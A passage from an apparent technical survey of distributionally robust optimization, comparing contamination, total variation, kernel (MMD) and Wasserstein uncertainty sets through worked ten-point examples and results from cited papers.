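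On the ten points, a variation set of radius 0.1 lets the adversary move 0.05 of the probability mass from x = 0 to anywhere. The risk under the reference distribution is 0.1. The worst-case risk is 0.15 if x cannot exceed 1, 1.35 if x can reach 5, 125.1 if x can reach 50, and infinite if x has no limit.

The duality formula for divergence sets leads to the same conclusion. When the growth constant is finite, the variables μ and λ have to satisfy an extra constraint:

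$$\mu + \lambda c_f \ge \ell(\theta; z) \quad \text{for every possible case } z.$$

If the loss is unbounded, no finite μ and λ can satisfy the constraint. Squared error is unbounded for every model when outputs can take any value, so every model has infinite worst-case risk and the min-max problem does not distinguish between them. KL has no such constraint because its $c_f$ is infinite.

### Contamination and total variation

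In spite of this, there is a good argument for sets that ignore distance. Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs will also meet some cartoons, perhaps one case in twenty. Its deployment distribution is 0.95P + 0.05R, where P is the distribution of photographs and R is the distribution of cartoons. Nobody has to know anything about R, or how far a cartoon is from a photograph, to write this down. A contamination set contains every distribution of this form:

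$$\mathcal{C}_\varepsilon(P) = \{\, (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R \;:\; R \text{ any distribution} \,\}.$$

Its worst-case risk follows at once, since the adversary puts all of R where the loss is highest:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \varepsilon \sup_z \ell(z).$$

The training average estimates the first term with ordinary sampling error, and the second term does not depend on the sample. The parameter ε is also easy to interpret. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) relates it to the probability that the information source is unreliable.

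The contamination set is an f-divergence set. Love and Bayraksan's generator for it is 0 when t is at least 1 − ε and infinite below that, so its growth constant is 0. Putting mass on unseen points therefore adds nothing to the divergence, and the only constraint is that no observed point may lose more than a fraction ε of its weight.

The CVaR set at level 1 − ε reverses the roles of the two distributions. Its members result from deleting a part of P, whereas members of the contamination set result from adding something to it. A total variation set of radius ε, with the generator ½|t − 1|, contains both sets. Chen and colleagues give a new proof of its worst-case risk, a known formula:

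$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}(\ell) + \varepsilon \sup_z \ell(z).$$

On the ten points with x limited to 5 and ε = 0.05, this gives 0.95 × (0.1/0.95) + 0.05 × 25 = 1.35, as before. The contamination set gives 1.345, because it shrinks every observed weight by 5% instead of taking all 0.05 of the probability mass from the zero-loss points.

These formulas imply that allowing unseen points changes the choice of model only if some models have a higher worst loss than others. Under the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, every classifier has a worst loss of 1 if R may pair any input with any label. The contamination objective is then (1 − ε) times the training error plus ε, so minimising it gives the same classifier as empirical risk minimization. The total variation objective likewise reduces to CVaR training. For the worst loss to differ between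 models, the loss must have an upper limit that depends on the model, or the trainer must restrict where the contamination can go.

### Restricting contamination to a likely region

Chen and colleagues restrict it with a region, learned from the data, that they call the bulk. They split the sample in two and use the first part to fit a score that measures how unusual a case is. One such score is the distance from the mean in units of the data's spread, which gives an ellipsoidal region. They use the second part to choose a threshold, and the region consists of all cases that score below it.

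They set the threshold somewhat higher than the sample suggests, to allow for sampling error. With m examples in the second part and confidence 1 − δ, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043. A region meant to hold 95% of the training distribution therefore needs a threshold that about 99.3% of the held-out examples fall below. With this margin, the region has the intended probability in at least 95% of repetitions.

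Training then minimises (1 − ε) times the expected loss inside the region plus ε times the highest loss inside it, and both terms are now finite. For a linear model with absolute error and an ellipsoid region, the highest loss is the absolute error at the region's centre plus a term that grows with the size of the model's coefficients. The second term of the objective therefore works like a penalty on large coefficients, and standard software can solve the problem. In the ten-point example, a region that ends at x = 2 gives a worst-case risk of 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.295.

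In regression, a single ellipsoid around inputs and outputs together would preserve the training relation between them, so the adversary could hardly change the output that goes with a given input. Chen and colleagues therefore used one region for the inputs and another for the price in their test on house prices.

The remedy gives up some of what made contamination sets attractive, because cases outside the region no longer count in the objective and the score brings back a measure of distance from the data. Chen and colleagues bound the deployment risk with an extra term for the cases left out. If the loss has a finite mean square, this term is the root mean square of the deployment loss times the square root of the probability outside the region. If 4% of deployment cases fall outside, the term is a fifth of the root-mean-square loss. The trainer usually can't learn these quantities from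 the training data, so Chen and colleagues describe the bound as a way of separating the sources of risk and choose ε by validation.

### Kernel sets and the population

Sampling error gives another reason to allow new points. If an uncertainty set contains the population distribution P, the worst-case risk is at least as high as the expected loss under P for every model at once. Unlike Duchi and Namkoong's bound, this guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the model class. Staib and Jegelka object to f-divergence sets because the population distribution is typically outside them.

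Their conclusion holds for continuous data even though their premise is too broad. A continuous population gives zero probability to the n training points that form the sample's support, so its divergence from the sample is f(0) + $c_f$, the largest value the divergence can take. For total variation, a set wide enough to contain such a population contains every distribution. For the Burg entropy and Neyman's χ², no set of finite radius contains such a population.

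A small total variation set can, however, contain a population with a limited number of outcomes. The earlier population, with probability 0.9 at x = 0, 0.09 at x = 1 and 0.01 at x = 5, has a total variation distance of only 0.01 from the ten observed points, so such a set contains it, but no KL set does.

The MMD avoids the problem for continuous data, because its kernel compares nearby points as well as identical ones. Staib and Jegelka use a standard result on how quickly the sample's average vector approaches the population's. For a kernel with k(z, z) at most 1, such as the Gaussian kernel, the population lies within the following radius of the sample with probability at least 1 − δ:

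$$r = \frac{2 + \sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.044, and four times as much data halves it. The formula does not contain the number of dimensions. For the Wasserstein distance, Staib and Jegelka cite a rate of n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. At that rate, halving the radius in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as much data.

A small radius can still give a large set. In many dimensions, most pairs of points may be so far apart that a Gaussian kernel of fixed width gives them a similarity near zero. The sample's average vector then has length about 1/√n, and every widely spread distribution has an average vector close to zero. All such distributions therefore lie about 1/√n from the sample, well inside the radius above. To avoid this, a trainer has to widen the kernel as the typical distance between examples grows.

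### The norm penalty

Each kernel comes with a space of functions, made from sums of the functions k(·, z) and their limits. The norm of a function in this space, written ‖g‖, is larger for functions that are large or that vary quickly. For such a function, the expected value under Q is the inner product of g with Q's average vector. If the loss ℓ belongs to the space and Q lies within distance r of the sample, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

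$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell] = \langle \ell,\; \mu_Q - \mu_{\hat P} \rangle \le r\,\|\ell\| ,$$

where μ denotes an average vector. The worst-case risk is therefore at most the average training loss plus r times the norm of the loss. Together with the radius above, this means that the trainer can minimise an average plus a penalty and obtain an upper bound on the population risk. The bound is not exact, because the ball around the sample's vector includes vectors that are not the average of any probability distribution.

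The penalty is hard to compute because it applies to the loss rather than the model. Even with squared error, the loss may not belong to the same function space as the model. Staib and Jegelka solve this problem for regression with a Gaussian kernel when some function fits the labels exactly. They prove that the product of two functions from the space lies in the space of a narrower kernel, and that its norm there is at most the product of their norms. The norm of the squared error is therefore at most the square of the norm of the model's error.

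Zhu and Diehl remove the requirement that the loss belong to the space. They look for a constant c and a function g in the space such that c + g lies on or above the loss at every possible case. Any such pair gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, and the lowest of these bounds equals it:

$$\min_{c,\,g} \; c + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n g(z_i) + r\,\|g\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(\theta; z) \le c + g(z) \text{ for every possible } z .$$

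The theorem needs only mild conditions on the loss, which need not be convex in θ. If the loss is convex in θ, the whole problem is convex too. The problem still has one constraint for every possible case, usually infinitely many, so practical algorithms have to approximate them. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) bases its own solution method on the same theorem.

The choice of kernel determines which differences between distributions the distance detects. Zhu and Diehl consider the kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, which compares only means. Under this kernel, the ten training points have distance zero from a distribution that puts probability 0.98 on x = 0 and 0.02 on x = 5, since both have mean 0.1. The uncertainty set therefore contains this second distribution at any radius, and the expected loss under it is 0.5. If the function space instead contained all bounded functions,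 the distance would become total variation. The dual problem would then be useless, because setting g equal to the loss would return the original problem. Zhu and Diehl recommend kernels such as the Gaussian, which can distinguish any two distributions and still allow efficient computation.

### Contamination inside a kernel set

MMD sets with a bounded kernel have the same weakness as contamination sets. Suppose √k(z, z) is at most κ for every z. Every average vector then has length at most κ. For a contaminated distribution Q = (1 − ε)$\hat P$ + εR,

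$$\|\mu_Q - \mu_{\hat P}\| = \varepsilon\,\|\mu_R - \mu_{\hat P}\| \le 2\kappa\varepsilon .$$

An MMD ball of radius 2κε therefore contains every ε-contamination of the sample, whatever R is. For the Gaussian kernel κ is 1, and Zhu and Diehl note that a ball of radius 2 contains all distributions. The Gaussian kernel is never negative, so the bound tightens to √2·ε, which is why shifting 0.1 of the mass to x = 5 in the ten-point table gave an MMD of 0.141.

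With 10,000 examples and radius 0.044, the MMD set contains every contamination of 2.2%. If the loss has no upper limit, the worst-case risk is infinite, and a larger sample does not help because the radius stays above zero. The norm penalty gives the same result, since every function in the Gaussian kernel's space is bounded and x² on the whole line therefore has no finite norm. MMD sets thus need bounded cases or bounded losses, and Zhu and Diehl assume a bounded domain for this reason among others. If the loss lies between 0 and B, contamination alone can raise the worst-case risk by up to 2.2% of B. That increase may be acceptable in classification, but it can be very large in regression with rare extreme outcomes.

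### States that a learner never visits

In control problems, an uncertainty set can describe doubt about what happens after an action. *Distributionally Robust Optimal and Safe Control of Stochastic Systems* estimates the distribution of the next state from recorded transitions, places an MMD ball around that estimate separately for each state and action, and tests the approach on thermostat-controlled equipment. Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the learner collects its own data by trial and error.

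Lu and colleagues study a learner that trains in one environment, such as a simulator, and must then do well in any environment near it. An environment is near if, for each state and action, its distribution of the next state lies in the total variation set of radius ρ around the training environment's. The learner trains for K episodes of H steps. The regret is the sum over episodes of the gap between the worst-case reward of the best policy and that of the policy the learner uses in that episode.

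They prove that for some problems every learning algorithm has a regret of order ρHK, so the average shortfall per episode is of order ρH however long training lasts. Suppose, for example, that a simulated robot never falls over, but the uncertainty set allows a fall with probability ρ, and that two versions of the simulator differ only in which action gets a fallen robot back on its feet. The learner sees the same data in both versions, so it cannot choose correctly in both.

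Lu and colleagues call this the curse of support shift. They also use the term for states that are common at deployment but extremely hard to reach in training. The problem does not arise if the learner can run the simulator from any state it chooses, or if it has recorded data that cover the deployment conditions well.

Learnability returns if the worst state under the best robust policy is assumed to have a value of exactly zero. An unrecoverable failure that ends all reward satisfies this assumption. Under the total variation formula above, the worst case for future rewards is (1 − ρ) times an average over the worst observed next states, plus ρ times the lowest value of any state. If that lowest value is zero, the second term vanishes, leaving a reweighting of next states that occur in training. The learner then no longer needs data from other states.

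The assumption therefore turns a support-expanding problem into a support-preserving one. Lu and colleagues show that the problem is equivalent, in a suitable sense, to one whose sets limit the ratio of deployment to training probabilities, as the CVaR set does. On problems that satisfy the assumption, their algorithm's regret grows like √K, up to logarithmic factors. The number of samples it needs for a given accuracy is proportional to the smaller of H and 1/ρ, so with H = 100 and ρ = 0.1 it needs about a tenth as many as with ρ = 0. They apply the algorithm to stock control, where an emergency state that the system cannot leave meets the assumption.

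## The case for optimal transport sets

A contamination set lets the adversary put its share of probability anywhere, and a Gaussian-kernel MMD barely separates a point at x = 5 from one at x = 50. In optimal transport sets, of which Wasserstein sets are the main kind, moving a point farther always uses more of the set's radius. This makes sense if deployment cases are displaced versions of training cases, because the size of the displacement should then decide whether a distribution belongs in the set. A new photograph, for example, often resembles an old one in slightly different light, and a patient's second blood pressure reading differs a little from the first.

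Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, criticize f-divergences because they either exclude unseen points, as the KL divergence does, or admit them regardless of their distance from the observed data, as the Burg entropy does.

### Three grey-scale images

Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the difference with an image from a poor device that reduces contrast, making black pixels lighter and white pixels darker. The decision maker has only this faded image. Its histogram, the share of pixels at each of 256 grey levels, is the reference distribution, and a useful uncertainty set would contain the histogram of the true image. A third image, too dark to show much detail, represents the kind of distribution that the decision maker doesn't need to guard against.

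| Distance from the faded image | True image | Dark image |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 5.05 | 2.33 |
| Wasserstein distance, order 1 | 30.7 | 84.0 |

A KL set with a radius between 2.33 and 5.05 contains the dark image but not the true one. Larger KL sets contain both and smaller ones contain neither, so no KL set contains the true image without the dark one. A Wasserstein set does so at any radius from 30.7 up to 84.0. The lower limit, 30.7, is the average number of grey levels by which the optimal transport plan moves a pixel to restore the contrast. This plan makes dark pixels a little darker and bright pixels a little brighter, whereas producing the dark image requires long moves from the bright end of the scale to the dark end.

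The example suits transport because Gao and Kleywegt made the faded image by shifting grey levels. Other changes favour the KL divergence. Suppose half of an image's pixels are at level 10 and half at level 250, and the camera tilts up to take in more sky, changing the shares to 40% and 60%. The KL divergence is only 0.02, while the Wasserstein distance is 24, not far below the distance to the true image in Gao and Kleywegt's example. Their result therefore supports Wasserstein sets for shifts that move cases to new values, but provides little evidence about shifts that change the proportions of existing cases.

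### The dual formula

A reweighting set reduces the adversary's n weights to two variables. For a Wasserstein set of order p and radius r, the adversary's choice ranges over infinitely many destinations, yet the dual has a single variable:

$$\max_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)] \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big\{ \lambda r^p + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{z}\,\big[\, \ell(\theta;z) - \lambda\, d(z,z_i)^p \,\big] \Big\}.$$

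Here λ is the penalty per unit of transport. Each training point moves to wherever the loss minus the transport penalty is greatest. The trainer averages these penalized losses, adds λrᵖ, the penalty for the whole transport budget, and picks the λ that minimizes the total.

The formula is simple because only the limit on total transport cost links the training points. A transport plan must send probability 1/n from every training point, but it may send it anywhere. If a penalty λ on transport cost replaces the limit, the adversary can find the best destination for each point separately. Any such penalty gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, because every distribution in the set has a transport cost of at most rᵖ. Gao and Kleywegt prove that the lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case risk for every order p ≥ 1, even when the reference distribution is not empirical. Their proof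 uses the optimality condition for λ to construct distributions in the set whose risk comes arbitrarily close to the lowest bound.

*Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, a tutorial by Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), gives the formula for general transport costs. Under mild continuity conditions, any cost function c(z, z′) that is zero when z = z′ can replace the distance raised to a power. Gao and Kleywegt add that many of the results hold even if the cost is not symmetric, so that c(a, b) can be larger than c(b, a).

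### The ten points under an order-2 set

In the ten-point example the loss is x², nine points are at 0 and one is at 1. Take order 2 and radius 0.2, which gives a transport budget of r² = 0.04. For a price λ above 1, the quantity z² − λ(z − xᵢ)² is greatest at

$$z = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda - 1}\, x_i .$$

The points at 0 therefore stay where they are, and the point at 1 moves to λ/(λ − 1). Substituting these destinations into the dual leaves

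$$\min_{\lambda > 1} \; \Big\{ 0.04\,\lambda + 0.1\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1} \Big\},$$

with its minimum at λ = 2.581. The point at 1 moves to 1.632, and the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × 1.632² = 0.266. The move uses up the budget exactly, since 0.1 × 0.632² = 0.04.

The adversary spends the whole budget on the point at 1 because the loss is steeper there. Moving a point from 0 by a distance s adds s² to its loss, while moving the point at 1 outward by s adds 2s + s² for the same transport cost. For any radius r, the worst-case risk in this example is (√0.1 + r)², and Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen give a formula of the same form for the worst-case variance of an investment portfolio. At radii above 0.684, the risk exceeds 1, the highest value that any reweighting of the ten points can reach.

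The formula also accounts for losses around the training data, as a second model shows. Suppose its loss is also x² up to a distance of 1 from zero but never exceeds 1. The two models have identical losses on the training data, so every KL, χ² or CVaR set gives them identical worst-case risks. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, reports this as a general property. Worst-case expectations over KL and other divergence sets depend only on how the losses are distributed under the reference distribution, while those over Wasserstein sets do not. With the order-2 Wasserstein set of radius 0.2, the worst-case risk is 0.266 for the first model and 0.14 for the second. Training against the Wasserstein set can therefore favour a model whose loss stays low around the data, a property that does not affect the worst-case risk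 under reweighting.

### The form of the worst case and the condition for it to exist

Whenever a worst-case distribution exists, Gao and Kleywegt show that one of them has at most n + 1 points, where n is the number of training points. All but one of the training points send their full mass to a single destination, and the remaining one may split its mass between two. At the optimal multiplier on the transport budget, a training point may have several equally good destinations at different distances. The adversary then chooses what share of each point's mass goes to the farthest destination rather than the nearest. This is a linear problem with one constraint, the transport budget, so it has a solution in which at most one share is neither zero nor one.

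Order 1 produces such a split on the ten points if x is capped at 5 and the radius stays at 0.2. Moving probability from 1 to 5 raises the loss by 24 over a distance of 4, or 6 per unit of distance, while moving it from 0 to 5 raises the loss by 5 per unit. The adversary therefore starts with the point at 1. Moving all of its probability would take a transport distance of 0.4, twice the radius, so half moves to 5 and half stays. The worst-case risk is 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.3.

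The total variation set is a special case of the Wasserstein set, because the Wasserstein distance equals total variation when the distance between any two different points is 1. The worst case over the total variation set also needs at most n + 1 points.

A worst case need not exist if cases can be arbitrarily far away. What matters is how fast the loss grows compared with the transport cost. Gao and Kleywegt define the growth rate, for any fixed point z₀, as

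$$\limsup_{d(z,z_0)\to\infty} \; \frac{\ell(\theta;z) - \ell(\theta;z_0)}{d(z,z_0)^p} .$$

If the growth rate is infinite, the worst-case risk is infinite at every radius above zero. If the growth rate is finite, the worst-case risk is also finite, and the optimal dual multiplier λ is at least the growth rate. A worst-case distribution exists whenever some optimal multiplier exceeds the growth rate. In the order-2 calculation, the growth rate was 1 and the optimal multiplier was 2.581, so a worst-case distribution exists.

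When the optimal dual multiplier equals the loss's growth rate, the adversary may approach the worst-case risk without reaching it. Suppose all the data are at 0, x cannot be negative, the loss is zero up to x = 1 and x − 1 after that, and the set has order 1 and radius 0.1. Moving probability 0.01 to x = 10 gives a risk of 0.09, and moving 0.001 to x = 100 gives 0.099. Moving less probability proportionally farther keeps increasing the risk, but it never reaches 0.1. The dual still gives the correct worst-case risk, so training can proceed, but there is no worst-case distribution to inspect.

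Gao and Kleywegt conclude from the growth condition that the order p should be at least the power at which the loss grows. Squared error needs an order of at least 2 unless the set of possible cases is bounded.

### Orders 1, 2 and infinity

The order determines how the adversary may divide the radius among the training points. Order 1 limits the average distance, order 2 the root mean square distance, and order infinity the greatest distance any probability moves. The next table shows each order applied to the ten points with radius 0.2.

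| Order | Worst case with x up to 5 | Risk with x up to 5 | Risk with no limit on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 at 0, 0.05 at 1, 0.05 at 5 | 1.3 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0.9 at 0, 0.1 at 1.632 | 0.266 | 0.266 |
| ∞ | 0.9 at 0.2, 0.1 at 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

An order-1 set lets the adversary move a tiny probability very far. At radius 0.02, the distance that corresponds to the small measurement error from 1 to 1.2, the adversary can send probability 0.0002 to x = 100 and add 2 to the risk of x², or send 0.00002 to x = 1,000 and add 20. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a case like this to show that more data may not help. If the true distribution puts all its probability at 0, the sample matches it exactly, but the worst-case risk of x² is still infinite at every positive radius. If instead the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, an order-1 set of radius r raises the risk by at most Lr, so order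 1 suits absolute error and the usual classification losses of linear models.

Under order infinity every point moves at most r, and the points no longer share a budget. The worst-case risk becomes

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{d(z,\,z_i)\le r} \ell(\theta;z) .$$

This is the objective of adversarial training, which replaces each training input with the nearby input on which the model does worst. It amounts to distributionally robust learning with an order-infinity transport set in which labels cannot change, though it is usually described without mentioning distributions. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, describe a version from robust optimization for the support vector machine, a linear classifier that penalises examples close to or beyond the boundary between two classes. Each example's input may shift by at most ρ in some norm. Finding the worst shift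 requires no search, because it reduces every example's margin by ρ times the dual norm of the weight vector.

Adversarial training, which corresponds to the order-infinity set, lets every example move up to the same distance. In the order-2 set, the worst case keeps the nine zeros fixed and moves the point at 1 more than three times as far as order infinity allows. A trainer who expects a small disturbance in every deployment input would choose order infinity, and one who expects large disturbances in a few inputs would choose a lower order.

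Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, regard the choice of Wasserstein order as a dilemma. At the same radius, a higher-order set lies inside a lower-order one, and its distributions stay closer to the data. However, sets of order 2 or higher exclude distributions without a finite variance, which matter in finance because extreme returns occur too often to ignore. Order 1 admits these distributions, along with others that Li and Mao consider too widely spread to be useful.

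Their remedy is to average the distances differently, for example with CVaR, which averages only the longest ones. In the earlier example, moving probability 0.0002 by 100 units gives an average distance of 0.02 over all the probability but 0.2 over the tenth that moves farthest. This move therefore uses ten times as much of the radius as it would under order 1, while shifting every point by the same small distance uses no more than before. The set can still include distributions with infinite variance, since CVaR needs only a finite mean.

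### Labels of moved inputs

Every point z in the dual formula includes both an input and an output. An unobserved input has no recorded output, so the transport cost must determine which outputs are possible there. The simplest rule, used in adversarial training, makes the cost of changing a label infinite, so a moved input keeps its original label.

A point can reasonably be assumed to keep its label after a small move, because a cat in weaker light is still a cat. The assumption fails once a move can cross from one class into another. Suppose the nine points at 0 have label A, the point at 1 has label B, and the set has order infinity. At radius 0.4, a classifier that switches from A to B at x = 0.5 makes no error under any distribution in the set. At radius 0.6, points of both classes can reach x = 0.5 with their old labels. Any prediction there is wrong for one class, and the lowest achievable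 worst-case error is 10%. The larger set therefore makes the classifier protect against cases that cannot arise if the true boundary is at 0.5.

A finite price for label changes is the usual alternative. Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026), in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, train fault detectors for industrial equipment, where sensors are noisy and different sites label the same fault differently. They use the cost

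$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \|x-x'\| + \kappa\,\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\},$$

in which the last term is κ if the labels differ and zero otherwise. The number κ is the distance at which moving an input costs as much as changing its label. With order 1 and radius r, the adversary can change at most a fraction r/κ of the labels, so a radius of 0.05 allows 5% if κ is 1 and 10% if κ is 0.5.

In the dual for the linear classifiers that Hernandez and colleagues use, the multiplier λ must be at least as high as the steepest slope of the loss if inputs can take any value. Moving an input then never raises the loss by more than the transport penalty. Each example contributes either its ordinary loss or its loss under the worst wrong label minus κλ, whichever is greater. A confident correct prediction has a very high loss under a wrong label, so a low κ discourages confidence.

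A finite penalty κ on label changes protects against labelling errors, but it does not ensure that moved inputs get their correct labels. It only adds distributions to the set, which still contains those in which an input crosses the class boundary with its old label. The adversary has no reason to use up part of the radius correcting a label when that would lower the loss. To exclude these distributions, the trainer has to keep the radius small compared with the distance between classes, or choose a distance under which inputs of different classes are far apart.

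In regression the output can move by degrees. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen use the cost ‖x − x′‖² + a|y − y′|², where an infinite a fixes the outputs. For a linear model with coefficients θ and squared error, the worst-case risk works out to

$$\Big( \sqrt{\text{average squared error}} + r\,\sqrt{\|\theta\|_*^2 + 1/a}\; \Big)^2 ,$$

where ‖θ‖₊, written with an asterisk in the formula, is the dual norm of the coefficients. Moving inputs without changing outputs thus has the same effect as a penalty on large coefficients. This makes sense in a linear model, where a small error in x matters in proportion to the coefficient that multiplies it. Letting outputs move too adds 1/a under the root.

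### Solving the inner maximization

Critics of Wasserstein sets have long objected that the worst case is too hard to compute. Each term of the dual requires maximizing a function over all possible cases, and the function can have many local maxima. According to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, the leading methods before 2015 relied on global optimization, which took considerable effort and did not guarantee the best solution.

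They responded by identifying losses for which the difficulty disappears. If the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions, the inner problem becomes a convex problem of finite size. It becomes linear if the pieces are linear and the distance is the sum or the maximum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. For other cases, Gao and Kleywegt approximate the worst-case risk by splitting each training point into K equal parts, each of which can move to a different place. The approximation approaches the worst-case risk as K grows.

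Standard convex reformulations add many variables and constraints and become slow even at moderate scale, as Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026) note in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*. Their method treats the inner problem as dividing the transport budget among the training points, which leaves a small separate problem for each point once its share is set. The method also constructs a worst-case distribution on n + 1 points, which earlier work had shown to exist without providing an efficient way to find it. In their experiments, it ran much faster than standard solvers on the reformulated problem.

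These results still require the loss to be a maximum of concave pieces, and a neural network's loss generally is not. A small radius helps somewhat with such models. Under order 2 the transport penalty is quadratic, so a high enough λ outweighs any upward curvature of the loss and leaves a function with a single peak. In the ten-point example this happens for every λ above 1. A small radius corresponds to a high λ, so the inner problem is manageable when the model is smooth and the displacements are small. At larger radii a search may stop at a lower peak and underestimate the worst-case risk by an unknown amount.

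### Discrete and implausible worst cases

Another objection is that the worst-case distribution consists of at most n + 1 points even if the population is continuous, and nobody expects deployment data to look like that.

The discreteness of the worst-case distribution does little harm by itself. The set also contains continuous distributions, and a model's risk under any of them is at most its worst-case risk. If the loss is continuous, we can shorten the moves slightly and spread each of the n + 1 points over a tiny neighbourhood. This gives a continuous distribution that stays within the radius and has almost the same risk. Sinkhorn sets go further by penalising concentrated transport plans. Gao and Kleywegt also compare the Wasserstein worst case with that of Scarf's newsvendor model. In Scarf's model, the worst demand distribution has only two points, however many observations were used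 to estimate the mean and variance, and it leads to orders that do badly under likelier demand. A Wasserstein worst case keeps a displaced copy of every observation.

The locations of the points are a more serious problem. Under order 1, some probability may land at an extreme value, and under any order, a moved point may combine values that never occur together, such as a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic one. A trainer who can state which cases are possible can exclude the others by restricting the supremum in the dual. Nobody can write down such a list for photographs, so the adversary can choose pixel patterns that no camera would produce.

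### The choice of distance

All the advantages claimed for Wasserstein sets depend on how the distance between outcomes is defined. *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties* (Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim, 2021) shows how much this definition can matter in a small network planning problem. A planner buys capacity on the links between suppliers and customers, and all traffic passes through three intermediate nodes that occasionally fail. Unmet demand costs 1,000 per unit. Failures are so rare that a plan based on the average over past observations needs at least 1,000 observations to come within 5% of the best expected cost.

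When Subramanyam and colleagues used a Wasserstein set of radius 0.001 and measured distance by the number of nodes whose state differs, the plans were much better and varied less from sample to sample. No radius gave a better plan than the one based on the plain average when they instead set the distance between any two different states to 1.

When all distances are equal, the adversary can move directly to the failure of all three nodes, where buying capacity doesn't help. When distance counts failed nodes, total failure is three times as far away as a single failure. A plan that routes everything through one node can then lose all its traffic at the shortest distance, so the planner has a reason to spread the capacity.

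Subramanyam and colleagues want a distance under which outcomes close to each other have similar probabilities and rarer outcomes lie farther from the normal state. A distance that counts failures meets both conditions fairly well. With ordinary numerical inputs, a more basic problem is that the distance depends on the units. Recording a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies the transport cost of every change in weight by a thousand, and the adversary will then alter other inputs. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee's method allows a Mahalanobis cost, which weights the changes by a matrix. If the matrix is the inverse of the data's covariance, the units cancel out, and a change that goes against the usual correlation between two inputs has a higher transport cost than one that follows it.

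Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen treat the choice of transport cost as a useful modelling tool, and point to examples in which a cost suited to the problem's geometry improved results on new data. Their argument is convincing where people know what kinds of disturbance to expect, such as failing nodes or noisy sensors. It is weaker for images. Shifting a finely detailed photograph by one pixel can change a large share of its pixel values considerably, although a viewer would hardly notice. Adding a faint pattern that no camera would record, however, can leave the image very close to the original in pixel distance.

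## The case for reweighting and moving at once

Deployment can change the proportions of cases and the cases themselves at once. In the earlier hospital example, patients over eighty go from one in ten to four in ten. Suppose the second hospital also has a device that reads every patient's blood pressure one unit too high. A KL set of any radius excludes this shift if any of the resulting readings is new. A transport set can contain it, but only by treating the additional elderly patients as younger patients who have aged. If transport cost is squared distance and the two age groups lie 10 units apart with the same spread of readings, the shift takes a budget of 0.3 × 100 = 30 for age and 1 for the device. A transport set with a budget of 31 also contains distributions in which every reading is off by about 5.6 units.

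Blanchet and colleagues distinguish errors in the probabilities of the observed cases from errors in the cases themselves, and propose an uncertainty set with a single radius for both kinds of error.

### A weight as an extra coordinate

Each training point $z_i$ gets a second coordinate, a weight w that starts at 1. The adversary moves the pair $(z_i, 1)$ to a new pair (z, w), and a cost function c puts a price on the whole move. The worst-case risk is

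$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,w\,\ell(\theta; z)\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c\big((z,w),(\hat z,1)\big)\big] \le r, \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[w] = 1,$$

where π is the plan that pairs each training point with its destination. If one of ten training points moves from x = 1 to x = 1.3 and its weight rises to 1.5, the new distribution has probability 0.15 at x = 1.3. The other nine weights must fall to compensate. The condition that the weights average 1 ensures that the weighted points still form a probability distribution.

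The choice of c determines the kind of set. Blanchet and colleagues obtain a Wasserstein set by assigning infinite cost to any change of weight and cost d(z, ẑ) to moving. All weights then stay at 1, and only the limit on transport cost remains.

The uncertainty set is a divergence set if moving a point has infinite cost and giving it weight $w$ has cost $f(w)$. A training point with final probability $q_i$ has weight $nq_i$, so the average cost is $\frac1n \sum_i f(nq_i)$, which is the f-divergence of $q$ from the empirical distribution.

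This is enough for KL and the modified χ² distance. A divergence with a finite growth constant also allows the adversary to put probability on an unseen point. The plan above cannot reach such a point because nothing may move. Blanchet and colleagues therefore add the point with the highest loss to the reference distribution, with a small probability ε and weight 0, and raise the other weights to 1/(1 − ε) so that the average stays at 1. Raising the extra point's weight to w gives it probability u = εw and adds $c_f u$ to the cost, as in the earlier formula. The adversary never needs a second extra point, but the point with the highest loss depends on the model, so the extra point has to change during training.

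### One cost for both errors

Blanchet and colleagues also propose a cost that allows both changes:

$$c\big((z,w),(\hat z,1)\big) = \theta_1\, w\, d(z,\hat z) + \theta_2\, f(w), \qquad \frac{1}{\theta_1} + \frac{1}{\theta_2} = 1 .$$

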